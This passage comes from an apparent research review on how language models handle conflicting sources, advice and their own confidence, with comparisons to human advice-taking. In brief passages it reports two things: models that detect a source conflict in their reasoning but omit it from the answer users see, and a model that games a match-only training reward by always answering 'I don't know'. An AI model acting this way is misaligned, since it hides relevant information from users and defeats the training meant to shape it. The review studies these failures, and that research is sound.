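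Pradhan and Goley counted a response as selective only if trust in impossible statistics fell while trust in valid ones rose. That standard is too strict. A model that had been too trusting in general could rightly lower its trust in both, as long as it lowered its trust in the impossible ones much more. Opus 4.5 did this even with the less specific instruction to check for consistency, which reduced the index by 0.24 for impossible statistics and by 0.05 for valid ones. Sonnet 4.5 did not. Its index fell by 0.15 for impossible statistics and by 0.17 for valid ones.

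### Is the signal still there inside the model?

Pradhan and Goley trained simple classifiers called probes on the activations of Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B to find out what the models represent internally. For each property, they took the difference between the average activations of two kinds of claim and measured how far new cases lay in that direction. They trained each probe on one scenario and tested it on another, so that it couldn't succeed just by recognising familiar words.

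In the message thread, a probe for suitable versus unsuitable methods transferred well between scenarios, with an AUROC of 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo. A probe for valid versus impossible statistics scored 0.52 and 0.56, close to chance. When the models read the claim alone, probes for validity did much better, averaging 0.87 and 0.88. Pradhan and Goley conclude that combining several sources suppresses the signal.

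That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. The averages for isolated claims score a consistently wrong probe as highly as a consistently right one, because both separate the two groups. A probe trained on the disease scenario ranked every retention case the wrong way round in both models. So even for isolated claims, the models had no single signal for an impossible number that worked in all three scenarios.

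OLMo's activations in the thread still distinguished "74.97–75.03%" from "72–78%". When the researchers trained and tested a probe within the retention scenario, it reached an AUROC of 0.995, though it may have detected only that the first interval contains more digits. The near-chance results therefore show that a general signal of validity was absent, not that the thread had erased every trace of the specific flaw.

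### Missing knowledge, unused knowledge or a sensible shortcut?

A model may trust an impossible statistic because it can't recognise the flaw, because it can but doesn't, or because checking is rarely worth the effort. In the advertising scenario, the models mostly seem to have lacked the knowledge they needed. In the disease scenario, they seem more likely to have had the knowledge but not used it, though this reading is subject to the doubts about the isolation test. In the retention scenario, they used part of what they knew.

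The case for trusting statistics without checking them is that published figures are nearly always consistent with each other, so a reader who does this will seldom be misled. A detailed method is also usually a good sign. Pradhan and Goley suggest that models learned to trust such text for this reason. Even if an analyst mistypes an interval, the retention rate may be right, so a model shouldn't disregard the estimate entirely. But this shortcut is sensible only when flawed figures are rare and mistakes do little harm, so a model should start checking when either condition no longer holds.

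It is easier to tell whether a model lacks a fact or fails to use it when the fact needs no calculation. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models two contradictory sources and each source's record of past accuracy. In one request, they asked which source had the better record. In a separate request, they asked which claim the evidence supported, then swapped the two records to see whether the choice changed. They also measured whether models favored a claim more when its reports came from independent evidence. The table shows six of the models. The first column is accuracy in percent, and the other two are changes in the models' choices in percentage points.

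| | Identified the better record | Effect of swapping the records | Effect of independent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0 | 88.3 | 26.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0 | 73.0 | 18.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8 | 33.0 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 6.3 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

All six models could identify the more reliable source, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain why their choices differed. Qwen3.8-27B never acted on that knowledge. GPT-6 Sol always did, but whether reports were independent had almost no effect on its choices. GPT-5.4 showed nearly the reverse pattern. A single score for "source evaluation" would therefore hide the fact that a model can handle one aspect of source quality well and another poorly.

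The shortcut explanation is weaker here because comparing two records takes little effort. However, these choices had no agreed right answer. Zhang and colleagues also measured only the swap's effect on choices, so the swap might have lowered Qwen3.8-27B's confidence without changing its choice.

One experiment could separate all three explanations for the impossible statistics:

- Show the model valid and impossible versions of a claim in equal numbers and ask which is which. A model that can't tell them apart lacks the knowledge.
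- If it can, put the same claims in the message thread and add a sentence to some of them saying that the figure is impossible. If the model then discounts the figure, it knew how to weigh the flaw but hadn't checked for it. If it doesn't, the fault is in how it weighs what it knows.
- In other threads, say only that many of the figures in this channel are wrong, or that a mistake would be costly. A model that uses a sensible shortcut should begin to check without being told what to look for.

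## Does a model notice a conflict between sources and say so?

Language models can often detect a contradiction between two documents when asked to check for one. But their ordinary answers often report one side and leave out the other. In two small models, stated confidence also stayed about as high as if the sources had agreed. Readers of such an answer can't tell that the model chose between sources, so they have no particular reason to check its choice.

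### How retrieval hides disagreement

Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The application searches the web or a document collection, copies passages it finds into the prompt, and has the model write an answer from them. The search selects passages for relevance and doesn't check whether they agree. If passage 2 says the railway bridge opened in 1932 and passage 4 says 1934, the model may write "The bridge opened in 1932" and cite passage 2. The citation is accurate, but the reader doesn't learn that another source gives a different date. The model may have chosen passage 2 because of a general preference, such as the preference for official sources that Schuster and colleagues found.

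*ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that searches for 25% of open-domain questions return contradictory evidence, even when the question is unambiguous. Short excerpts can also make compatible sources look contradictory. In *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a search for "When did Toyota first come?" returned snippets giving 1933, 1937 and 1955, but the full articles showed that the dates referred to different events in the company's history.

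### What each kind of conflict calls for

Cattan and colleagues collected 458 questions with about nine search results each. Expert annotators labelled how the results were related, and each label has its own expected reply:

| Relation between sources | Example | Expected reply | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree | When did the Titanic set sail? | A direct answer without added doubt | 161 |
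| They give compatible answers to an ambiguous question | Is public transportation faster than driving in cities? | Combine the answers without presenting a debate | 115 |
| They differ in opinion or research findings | Is fasting beneficial for people with diabetes? | Summarise each side neutrally | 115 |
| Some are outdated | How many countries have recognised same-sex marriage? | Give the latest figure, and perhaps mention the older ones as old | 62 |
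| Some are false | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | Give the right answer and ignore the false one | 5 |

A model is sometimes wrong to say that sources disagree. If one source dates a railway bridge by its completion and another by its first train, a good answer gives both dates and explains the difference. Ignoring a false source is more debatable, because a reader who later finds the false claim would benefit from a warning. In medicine, the best reply to conflicting evidence may be "I don't know", which Liu and colleagues mention in their survey as a way to pass the case to a clinician.

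Cattan and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025 and had another model judge whether each answer followed the expected reply. With a plain prompt, 59% to 68% did. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with step-by-step reasoning, had these scores, in percent:

| | Plain prompt | Model names the relation first | Prompt gives the right relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources agree | 78 | 75 | 90 |
| Compatible answers | 83 | 83 | 95 |
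| Outdated or false sources | 74 | 76 | 80 |
| Differing opinions or findings | 36 | 73 | 88 |

Naming the relation between the sources first raised the overall score from 68% to 77%. Nearly all of the gain came from questions where the sources held differing opinions, with about 43 more appropriate answers. Where the sources agreed, there were about six fewer. The usual measures of answer quality would not have shown the problem, because an answer can score well on them and still present only one side of a debate. With the plain prompt, 96% of Gemini's factual sentences had support in the search results, and where a question had one right answer, Gemini included it 91% of the time.

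### Detecting a contradiction on request

Some of the failures could come from models not noticing the contradiction. Hou, Pascale and colleagues (2024), in *WikiContradict*, tested this on models that are now old. They built 253 questions from contradictions that Wikipedia editors had flagged, such as whether two or three monks know the recipe for Chartreuse. People checked the models' replies to 48 of the questions. When asked directly whether the passages contradicted each other, GPT-4 found the contradiction and explained it reasonably in about 88% of cases, and Llama 3 70B in 77%.

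The researchers then edited the passages to remove the contradictions and asked the models again. GPT-4 judged only 44% of the edited pairs consistent, and Llama 3 only 48%. In the rest, they reported a conflict that wasn't there. Counting these reports as false alarms, d′, which measures how well a model distinguishes contradictory pairs from consistent ones, was only about 1.0 for GPT-4 and 0.7 for Llama 3. Much of their apparent skill at detecting contradictions came from a tendency to report one whether or not it existed.

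A newer test had much better results. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues combined existing datasets into ConflictBench, which has 2,293 items, each a claim with several documents. Of these items, 1,280 contain a conflict. Gemini 3.5 Flash labelled each document separately as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant, and the researchers counted a conflict whenever a claim had both supporting and contradicting labels. This method found 90% of the conflicts and raised a false alarm on only 2% of the other items, which gives a d′ of about 3.3.

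Part of the improvement probably comes from an easier task. Many of ConflictBench's contradictions were made by replacing a correct answer with a wrong one, whereas 36% of those in *WikiContradict* take some reasoning to find. In one of these, the reader has to subtract 1,195 from 1,959 to see that two passages disagree about how many people survived the sinking of the *Lusitania*. Checking one document at a time is also easier than reading them all at once. Still, the result shows that a recent model can supply the information needed to disclose most conflicts of this kind.

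### What ordinary answers disclose

A model that can detect a conflict won't necessarily mention it. With a plain prompt, the five models in the human evaluation by Hou and colleagues gave a fully correct answer to between 2% and 10% of the questions. Telling them to take contradictions into account raised this to between 10% and 44%. Llama 3 70B improved the most, from 5 of the 48 questions to 21. GPT-4 went from 3 to 5, even though it could identify most of the contradictions when asked.

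These figures understate disclosure, because an answer that reported both versions but preferred one counted as only partly correct. That rule suits a conflict between two equally credible Wikipedia passages, but it would wrongly penalise an answer that favoured one source for a good reason.

For newer models, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues split each answer into separate claims and calculated the share that had both support and contradiction in the sources:

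ConflictScore-Count = claims with conflicting evidence / all claims in the answer

A lower score is better because a claim that acknowledges both views should have no document against it. On 100 contentious questions, GPT-5.4-Mini scored 0.51, GPT-5.4-Nano 0.53 and Qwen3-32B 0.54. Two prompts asking for balance changed these scores by at most 0.02, and the stronger prompt made Qwen3-32B's score slightly worse.

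This seems to contradict the large improvement on differing opinions in Cattan and colleagues' experiment, which included questions from the same source. But the two experiments used different prompts and measures. Cattan and colleagues judged whole answers, while the other measure splits answers into claims. A balanced answer might give the case for a view in one sentence and the case against it in the next, and each sentence could still count as conflicted because some documents support it and others contradict it. The score of about one half is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that models fail to mention conflicts.

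In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) mixed several kinds of conflict in one prompt. Their benchmark, RAMDocs, has 500 ambiguous questions, such as the birth year of Michael Jordan, who may be the basketball player or the professor. Questions have an average of 2.2 valid answers and come with an average of 5.5 documents, some of them false or irrelevant. A response passes only if it includes every valid answer and no false one. With ordinary prompting, Llama 3.3 70B passed on 32.6% of the questions, GPT-4o-mini on 25.0% and Qwen2.5 72B on 20.6%. All three models date from 2024.

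RAMDocs doesn't measure whether a model discloses a conflict, since a model can pass by listing two birth years without explaining why there are two. In a separate test with only accurate documents, Wang and colleagues kept one document supporting one valid answer and increased the number supporting the other from one to three. Llama's score fell by up to 8%, apparently because it more often left out the answer with fewer supporting documents.

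### Noticing without saying

Models can also fail to mention that a document contradicts what they already know. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They took questions that every model usually got right on its own and added a document arguing for a wrong answer. The models had to choose an answer and justify it in two to four sentences. Only about a third of the justifications mentioned the contradiction. GPT-5.4 mentioned it most often.

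Gemini and the two open models, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro, mentioned the conflict substantially more often in their step-by-step reasoning than in the justification that users see. When a model mentioned the conflict only in its reasoning, it had detected the problem but left it out of the justification, which is a failure of control rather than monitoring. Claude, by contrast, mentioned conflicts far more often in its justification than in its reasoning.

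All five models were more likely to keep their original, correct answer when they mentioned the conflict. Noticing the conflict may have protected them from the misleading document, but the decision to reject the document may instead have led to the mention, since a model that rejects a document has to explain why. Gemini and Qwen also sometimes mentioned the conflict and adopted the document's answer anyway.

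In a more realistic version, the false document came with a request, such as to update a personal blog or draft an official leaflet. The models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. Models supplied the plausibility ratings, so this partly means that they didn't object to what they found believable. This is still a problem for users, who are least likely to catch a plausible error themselves. The models flagged conflicts about as often when the stakes were higher.

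Assefa and Cho (2026), in *Hidden Commitment*, looked inside two very small models, Qwen 0.8B and Gemma 3 1B, for the difference between choosing an answer and disclosing that the sources conflict. Each prompt contained two documents with incompatible answers. Even when told to describe any disagreement before answering, Qwen did so only 35.3% of the time.

A direction in Qwen's layer 13 activations showed which document it was answering from, with an AUROC of 0.99. This signal was strongest while Qwen was writing the answer, so it reveals little more than the answer itself does. The stronger evidence is that pushing the activations along this direction changed which document Qwen used. Whether Qwen would mention the conflict depended more on a different direction, at layer 17, just before the reply began. Assefa and Cho pushed Qwen along that second direction on 109 prompts where it had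 ignored the instruction to disclose. This made it acknowledge the conflict in 29 cases, and adding another direction that discouraged one-sided answers raised the number to 46. In Qwen, choosing a source and reporting the disagreement are partly separate processes, so a model could get better at choosing without reporting disagreements more often. Larger models may work differently.

### Does confidence fall when the documents disagree?

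Even when an answer doesn't mention a conflict, lower expressed confidence could still warn the reader. If two independent, equally reliable passages support opposite answers to a two-option question, the model's confidence should return to what it was before it read either one. An irrelevant passage should leave confidence unchanged.

*NOVA* (2026) tested this with stated confidence in Llama 3.1 8B and a DeepSeek reasoning model built on it. The models answered questions from correct passages alone, then with passages of other kinds added:

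| Added to the correct passages | Average confidence | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant passages | Rose | Worse |
| Relevant but unhelpful passages | Rose | Worse |
| Passages supporting a wrong answer | About the same | Much worse |

Given contradictory passages, the models tended to commit to one answer with about the same confidence as when all the evidence was correct. The added passages caused more errors, and the confidence ratings no longer tracked whether the answers were correct. Confidence also rose with irrelevant passages, which is just as hard to justify. Perhaps the models treat a longer prompt as better evidence, but the experiment doesn't test this.

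These are small models from 2024 and early 2025, so the result may not hold for current systems. The result is also about stated confidence, which can reflect a model's commitment to an answer as well as its estimate of how likely the answer is to be right.

### Can a reader rely on "probably"?

Most users see a model's confidence expressed in phrases such as "probably" or "I think" rather than in numbers. A model might use these phrases differently from people and still be informative if it used each one consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models for this consistency on 11 sets of questions.

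They estimated a model's internal confidence in a sentence by sampling other replies and measuring the share that didn't contradict it. A phrase's value was the average internal confidence of the sentences that contained it. If a model's sentences with "probably" averaged 0.7 on trivia questions, "probably" meant 0.7 for that model on that task.

The table gives the average error when these values were used to predict internal confidence in new sentences. It also shows how consistently each model ranked its phrases across tasks, where 1 means the order was always the same.

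| | Error, same task | Error, other tasks | Ranking, including sentences without a hedge | Ranking, hedges only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |

The phrases had fairly stable meanings within one task but were less stable across tasks, where GPT-5's error rose from 0.11 to 0.26. In most models, much of the consistency in the ranking came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. Whether a model hedged indicated something about its internal confidence, but the choice between "probably" and "possibly" added little. In Gemini 3.1 Pro, the values of different phrases typically varied by only 8% of their average within a task.

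Liu and Cohan didn't give the models conflicting documents, and their measure can't detect a conflict that a model always settles the same way. Suppose a model reads both dates for the railway bridge and picks 1932 in all 20 of its sampled replies. Its internal confidence would be 1 by this measure, and an unhedged "The bridge opened in 1932" would count as faithful. Even perfectly reliable hedges wouldn't reveal the conflict, so the model would need to say separately that its sources disagree.

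### Hedging everything and hedging where sources conflict

Suppose sources conflict on 30 of 100 questions. One system adds "sources may differ" to every answer. Another adds a warning to 24 of the 30 answers with a conflict and to 7 of the other 70. A benchmark that counted only disclosed conflicts would score the first system at 100% and the second at 80%. But only 30% of the first system's warnings point to a real conflict, compared with 77% of the second's. A reader of the first system's answers has to check all 100 or ignore the warnings, much like a user of the model that gives every answer 70% confidence.

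When GPT-4 was tested on finding contradictions in 2024, it reported one in more than half of the consistent pairs. Needless doubt was also common in the bad answers that Cattan and colleagues sampled for questions on which the sources agreed. The recent models that Luo and colleagues tested were more selective. They flagged far fewer conflicts when the added document was correct, although they still flagged some. A test of whether models disclose conflicts should include cases without one, because otherwise a model can raise its score by reporting a conflict every time.

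A useful warning also has to identify the conflict. "The engineering register gives 1932, but a local history page gives 1934" lets the reader compare the two sources, while "probably 1932" doesn't reveal that there are two. Luo and colleagues scored whether answers made clear which claims came from the document and which from the model. Answers became less clear about this as the documents became more formal and looked more authoritative.

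## How do people handle disagreement, and how far does the comparison hold?

People usually move too little towards an adviser's estimate. The models in the two-turn experiment moved too far when an adviser opposed them, at least when their first answer was hidden. Both people and models also favour an answer because they have already given it. People normally remember their first answer, so the fairest comparison is with a model that is shown its own, and the contrast is much weaker in that case.

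### How far people move towards advice

Psychologists usually study advice with a judge-adviser task. A participant estimates a quantity, such as the distance between two cities, sees an adviser's estimate and may then revise their own. Experiments by Harvey and Fischer, Yaniv and others found that advice improves people's estimates, according to *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*. But people give their own estimate too much weight, a tendency called egocentric discounting, so their estimates improve less than they could.

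*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets from 17,296 participants. The average weight of advice was 0.39. It was 0.32 when the adviser's description suggested poor advice, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.48 when it suggested good advice. The best weight for an equally accurate, independent adviser is 0.5, and for an expert it should be higher. People therefore gave more weight to advisers who seemed better, but not much more.

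Neutral advisers had more influence on subjective or uncertain questions, such as stock forecasts (0.55), than on questions with one correct answer (0.35). Bailey and colleagues found no evidence that age, gender or a culture's individualism made a difference. The true average weight may be somewhat below 0.39, because their statistical checks suggest that studies with low weights are missing from the literature. Researchers also tend to record a move away from the advice as zero, which raises the average slightly.

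A weight of 0.5 is only a rough standard, since the best weight changes from one question to the next. Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, calculated the best weight for each trial. Participants watched a field of dots for half a second, estimated the direction in which some of the dots were moving together, and gave the probability that their estimate was within 10 degrees of the true direction. They then saw the estimate and confidence of an adviser they had been told was artificial, made a final estimate and learned the right answer. Each participant completed 54 trials with each of seven advisers. One adviser, for example, was 20 percentage points more accurate than the participant. Another was no more accurate, but its confidence ratings were much better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

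In the first experiment, advice raised participants' accuracy from 42% to 51%. The average weight of advice was 0.36, although the advisers were on average as accurate as the participants. Participants fell furthest short of an ideal observer with the more accurate adviser, gaining 16 points when an ideal observer would have gained 12 more. They would have scored 6 points higher by copying that adviser every time. They also responded about as strongly to an adviser's average confidence as to its accuracy, even though average confidence did not predict accuracy in this experiment.

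### Why people discount advice

People may discount advice because they start from their own estimate and don't adjust it enough. Another common explanation is that they know the reasons for their own estimate but not the adviser's. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* attributes discounting to confidence in one's first decision combined with low trust in the advice.

In a second experiment, Zonca and colleagues told participants their own accuracy, average confidence and metacognitive sensitivity, along with the adviser's. The same errors persisted, so ignorance of the adviser's ability can't be the whole explanation. A person who knows both track records can decide how much weight the advice deserves without knowing the adviser's reasons, but participants did not use this information well from trial to trial. Some language models have a similar weakness. For example, Qwen3.8-27B could identify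 the source with the better record but ignored the record when choosing between claims.

Some caution is useful, because other people can be mistaken or dishonest. Sperber and colleagues (2010) called the checks people use to avoid being misinformed "epistemic vigilance". These checks cover both the source (whether the speaker is competent and honest) and the content (whether the claim is consistent and fits what one already knows). People can check the content without knowing anything about the source. For example, a reader might doubt a local history page because nobody signed it, or because it dates the first train across the railway bridge to a year before the bridge was finished.

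*Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* notes that people show a consistent bias towards their own opinions only in research on advice. When they revise probabilities, they sometimes rely too much on their prior beliefs and sometimes neglect them. This difference suggests that people are wary of what others tell them in particular, rather than reluctant to change their beliefs in general. But participants in the experiments with moving dots also discounted the artificial advisers, which had no apparent motive to deceive them. Wariness of dishonesty therefore can't explain all of the discounting, unless people apply it out of habit where it serves no purpose.

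### The pull of an earlier choice

People lean towards their own earlier choices even when nobody advises them. Kumaran and colleagues describe an experiment by Jazayeri and Movshon (2007) in which participants made a two-way choice about the direction of moving dots and then estimated the exact direction. Their estimates leaned heavily towards the side they had chosen.

One explanation is that people treat a choice as settled once they have made it. Suppose a participant has to decide whether the dots are moving clockwise or anticlockwise of a reference line. Her best estimate is 2 degrees clockwise, with a standard deviation of 8 degrees, so she is 60% confident in "clockwise". If she chooses "clockwise" and then ignores every anticlockwise direction, her best estimate moves from 2 to 7 degrees clockwise without any new evidence.

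This sacrifices accuracy, but it saves her from holding every possibility in mind and keeps her later actions consistent with a choice that she may not be able to undo. Favouring what one chose may also reduce regret, a possible benefit for which Kumaran and colleagues cite research by Henkel and Mather (2007) on memory for choices. They also see a parallel between that research and their own finding that Gemma's bias disappeared when the prompt attributed its answer to a different model. The parallel is only in behaviour, though, and there is no good reason to think that Gemma favours its answer to avoid regret.

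### One's own action as evidence

People can also doubt a choice they have just made, and they often notice their errors without feedback. A person who presses a key too soon may realise a moment later that it was the wrong one. Yeung and Summerfield (2012), in *Metacognition in human decision-making*, trace both error detection and confidence to processing that continues after the decision. The two-turn experiment took its design from studies of changes of mind in perception, including those by Resulaj and colleagues (2009) and Fleming and colleagues (2018).

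People are sometimes less than 0.5 confident in a choice they have just made between two options. A first-order account can't explain this, because if a single signal determined both choice and confidence, confidence would never fall below 0.5. In *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, Fleming and Daw (2017) proposed a second-order account with two related but not identical signals. The action signal determines the choice, and the person uses the confidence signal to judge whether that choice was correct.

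On this account, people judge their own choice in the way they would judge someone else's. They combine the confidence signal with the fact that they made the choice, which is evidence about the action signal:

P(d | X, a) ∝ P(d | X) × P(a | X, d)

Here d is the true direction, X is the confidence signal and a is the action. Confidence is the resulting probability that the action matches the true direction.

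Suppose dots move left or right, and both signals average −1 for left and +1 for right, with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.6. A participant presses "right". The equation then gives these values for confidence in that answer:

| Confidence signal | From the signal alone | With the action as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (favours left) | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| 0 (neutral) | 0.50 | 0.69 |
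| +1 (favours right) | 0.88 | 0.92 |

In the middle row, the participant has no other evidence for "right", but having pressed that key suggests that something favoured it at the time. In the top row, confidence rises but stays below 0.5, so the participant recognises a probable error. If the two signals were identical, the action would add no information.

The account predicts that people who rate their confidence after acting, rather than before, will better separate their right answers from their wrong ones but be less confident on average. For example, a participant with a signal of −1 would be 0.88 confident, before acting, in the response she expects to give. She will usually press "left" and become 0.92 confident, but 14% of the time she will press "right" and be only 0.34 confident in that answer. Her average confidence after acting is therefore 0.84.

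The prediction about sensitivity has better support than the one about average confidence. Fleming and Daw discuss an experiment by Siedlecka and colleagues in which participants judged whether a word solved an anagram. Those who decided before rating their confidence had higher metacognitive sensitivity than those who rated it first. Their confidence was also lower, but not significantly. In two experiments reported in *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making*, people had higher metacognitive efficiency when information about their own action was available, but average confidence fell in only one of them.

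Kumaran and colleagues suggest that Gemma uses its visible answer in a similar way, as a stand-in for the evidence behind it. Seeing its answer raised Gemma's confidence. This is compatible with the prediction of lower confidence after acting, because their measure follows the option that Gemma chose first, and the second-order account also predicts a rise on that measure. In the example with a signal of −1, average confidence in the chosen option is 0.77 from the signal alone and 0.84 once the action counts as evidence.

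Such a rise is justified only if the choice reflects evidence that is no longer available, but the knowledge behind Gemma's answer was still available. The second-order account can therefore describe the form of Gemma's error, but it doesn't justify it.

### When a confirmation bias does little harm

Confirmation bias is the tendency to give more weight to evidence that supports one's view than to evidence against it. Rollwage and Fleming (2021), in *Confirmation bias is adaptive when coupled with efficient metacognition*, argue that it can be useful for someone who knows when they are probably wrong. They tested this with simulations in which an agent made a two-option choice, received more evidence and chose again. In one version, the bias depended on the agent's confidence c in its first choice:

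weight of confirming evidence = 1 + 2b(c − 0.5)

weight of contrary evidence = 1 − 2b(c − 0.5)

These weights multiply the log-odds of the new evidence, and b is the strength of the bias, from 0 to 1. When b is 1, an agent that is 0.75 confident gives confirming evidence 1.5 times its normal weight and contrary evidence half. An agent that is 0.50 confident shows no bias, and one that is certain ignores all contrary evidence.

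A strong bias that did not depend on confidence lowered average accuracy from 85% to about 77%. The confidence-dependent bias did much less harm, and its effect depended on the M-ratio. Agents with this bias did worse than an unbiased agent that followed Bayes' rule when their M-ratio was below 1, and better when it was above 1. At an M-ratio of 1, the difference was not significant for evidence of intermediate strength.

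The biased agent could beat the unbiased agent, which used Bayes' rule, because it had more information. An M-ratio above 1 means that confidence draws on evidence that the choice did not use, and the unbiased agent never received that evidence. An agent that combined all the evidence by Bayes' rule would do at least as well as the biased one. The simulations therefore suggest that a confidence-dependent bias can be a workable shortcut, but they don't show that it is better than correct updating.

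People seem to behave somewhat like the confidence-dependent agent. Rollwage and Fleming describe earlier brain recordings in which people favoured confirming evidence when they had been confident in a decision, but processed new evidence largely without bias when they had been unsure. In another of their experiments, people with poorer metacognition were less sensitive to evidence that could have corrected their mistakes.

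Gemma 3 12B also resisted opposing advice when it was confident enough, but it needed much higher confidence than an ideal observer would. Kumaran and colleagues found no confirmation bias when the model's answer was hidden. They couldn't test for one properly when the answer was visible, because the model's confidence was already too high for supporting advice to raise it much. If a language model did have this bias, the simulations would do little to justify it, because the M-ratios measured in recent models are mostly below 1.

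### People and models on the same confidence task

Unlike the work described so far, Cash and colleagues (2025) gave people and models the same tasks. According to Steyvers and Peters' summary, both tended to be overconfident, and their confidence was about equally good at separating right answers from wrong ones. However, the comparison measured this sensitivity with AUROC and did not correct for accuracy, so similar scores could hide a difference in self-knowledge if one group was better at the tasks.

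Steyvers and Peters list other similarities. Models translate phrases such as "likely" into numbers much as people do on average. In one experiment, a model predicted its own behaviour better than another model could, which some researchers interpret as a form of introspection. Predicting an answer is different from predicting whether it will be right, and Moran and Whiting found that models' predictions of their own correctness mostly reflected difficulty that all the models shared.

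Steyvers and Peters suggest that a model, unlike a person, may not evaluate its own answer separately unless the prompt asks it to. Later experiments on Gemma 3 27B count against this, since the model had already stored an evaluation before it was asked for a rating. Models are also more likely than people to confuse a speaker's belief with their own when they interpret an uncertain statement. This matters in a disagreement because a model has to distinguish the two beliefs to weigh them against each other.

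Training seems to affect people and models differently. Feedback can improve people's calibration, but Steyvers and Peters found no evidence that it improves their metacognitive sensitivity. In models, further training has improved both. It is also unclear how far metacognition in either group carries over from one subject to another. In people, some of the processes behind it seem to be general and others specific to perception or memory, and nobody has tested models as thoroughly.

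People and models also show their confidence in different ways. People judge how sure someone else is partly by how long they take to reply, but this cue doesn't carry over to language models. Users treat longer answers from a model as more confident, even when the model's internal confidence is the same. A person who disagrees with a model may therefore defer to it just because its answer is long.

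### Testing the comparison

These are the main similarities and differences in how people and the models in the two-turn experiment respond to disagreement:

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Their own earlier answer | Later judgements lean towards it | Seeing it raises confidence and makes switching rarer |
| Advice | Usually too little weight | Too much weight to opposing advice when the first answer is hidden |
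| Adviser's quality | Too little adjustment | Gemma 3 12B adjusted a lot, but also followed advice no better than chance |
| Errors despite knowing the adviser's accuracy | Yes | Yes |

The second row shows the best-known contrast, but it depends on hiding the model's first answer. When that answer was visible, which is closer to a person's situation, Gemma 3 12B adjusted slightly too little, as people do, and only GPT-4o clearly adjusted too much.

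Gemma's moderate response came from two errors that largely cancelled, and people's discounting of advice could have a similar cause. Someone who moves 39% of the way toward the advice may think little of it, or may take it seriously but be strongly attached to their own estimate. Hiding Gemma's first answer from it separated the two errors, but the same method can't separate these explanations in people, because they remember their first answer.

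The measurements differ too. The human averages come from numerical estimates, and Bailey and colleagues did not include choices between options. The models chose between two options, and the researchers measured their confidence from token probabilities. A person's confidence rating is a deliberate report, so a model's stated confidence resembles it more than token probabilities do. Neither reflects only how likely an answer is to be right. Steyvers and Peters point out that apparent overconfidence in people can be a sensible response to rewards and penalties, and stated confidence in models partly reflects readiness to commit to an answer.

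People and models may behave the same way for different reasons. People may stand by a choice to save effort or avoid regret, but a model processes the question again in the second turn whether or not it keeps its answer. Models may defer to an adviser because their training rewarded agreement, which has no close equivalent in an experiment where an anonymous participant sees a number on a screen. The human findings are therefore more useful for suggesting experiments to try on models than for explaining what the models do.

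Researchers could compare people and models directly by giving both the same two-option questions and the same opposing advice, stating the adviser's accuracy and leaving the first answer visible. They could then measure how often each group switches answers at the same level of initial accuracy. This would avoid comparing ratings with token probabilities, because both groups would either keep or change their answers.

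## Can training or prompting make models handle disagreement better?

Training can make a language model much better at telling which questions it can answer and bring its stated confidence closer to its accuracy. It can also teach a model to learn from a series of observations nearly as well as Bayes' rule allows. In most models, the right prompt greatly reduces how much a user's opinion sways the answer. But researchers have mostly measured these gains without contradicting the model, so it is unclear how well they hold up in a disagreement.

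### What counts as an improvement

The goal is selective updating: accepting good evidence and resisting bad evidence. The two-level model from the first section answers 100 two-option questions and gets 54 of its 60 more confident answers right, but only 16 of its 40 less confident ones. An adviser then answers the same questions and is equally accurate on both groups. The table shows how many final answers are right under three policies.

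| | Adviser right 50% of the time | Adviser right 70% | Adviser right 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never change an answer | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Always take the adviser's answer | 50 | 70 | 95 |
| Take it only on the 40 less confident answers | 74 | 82 | 92 |

A model that never changes its answers can't be misled by bad advisers, but it also can't benefit from good advice. With the first two advisers, yielding only on its less confident answers works best. With the third, the model should always yield, because even its more confident answers, which are right 90% of the time, are less reliable than the adviser's. To update selectively, a model therefore needs to know which of its answers are doubtful and judge how reliable the source is.

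Each remedy therefore has to be judged on the corrections a model accepts as well as the errors it resists.

### Training a model to know what it knows

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, asked a model each trivia question in two separate conversations. One asked for the answer, and the other asked only whether the model knew it. The training then gave points for the two replies together:

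| | Says it knows | Says it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 1 |

The extra point for a right answer keeps the model from earning full reward by always claiming ignorance. When the researchers rewarded only a match between the two replies, the model learned to answer every question with "I don't know", which made its claims of ignorance correct. Gentler training with this match-only reward avoided that extreme but still lowered accuracy from 43% to 36%.

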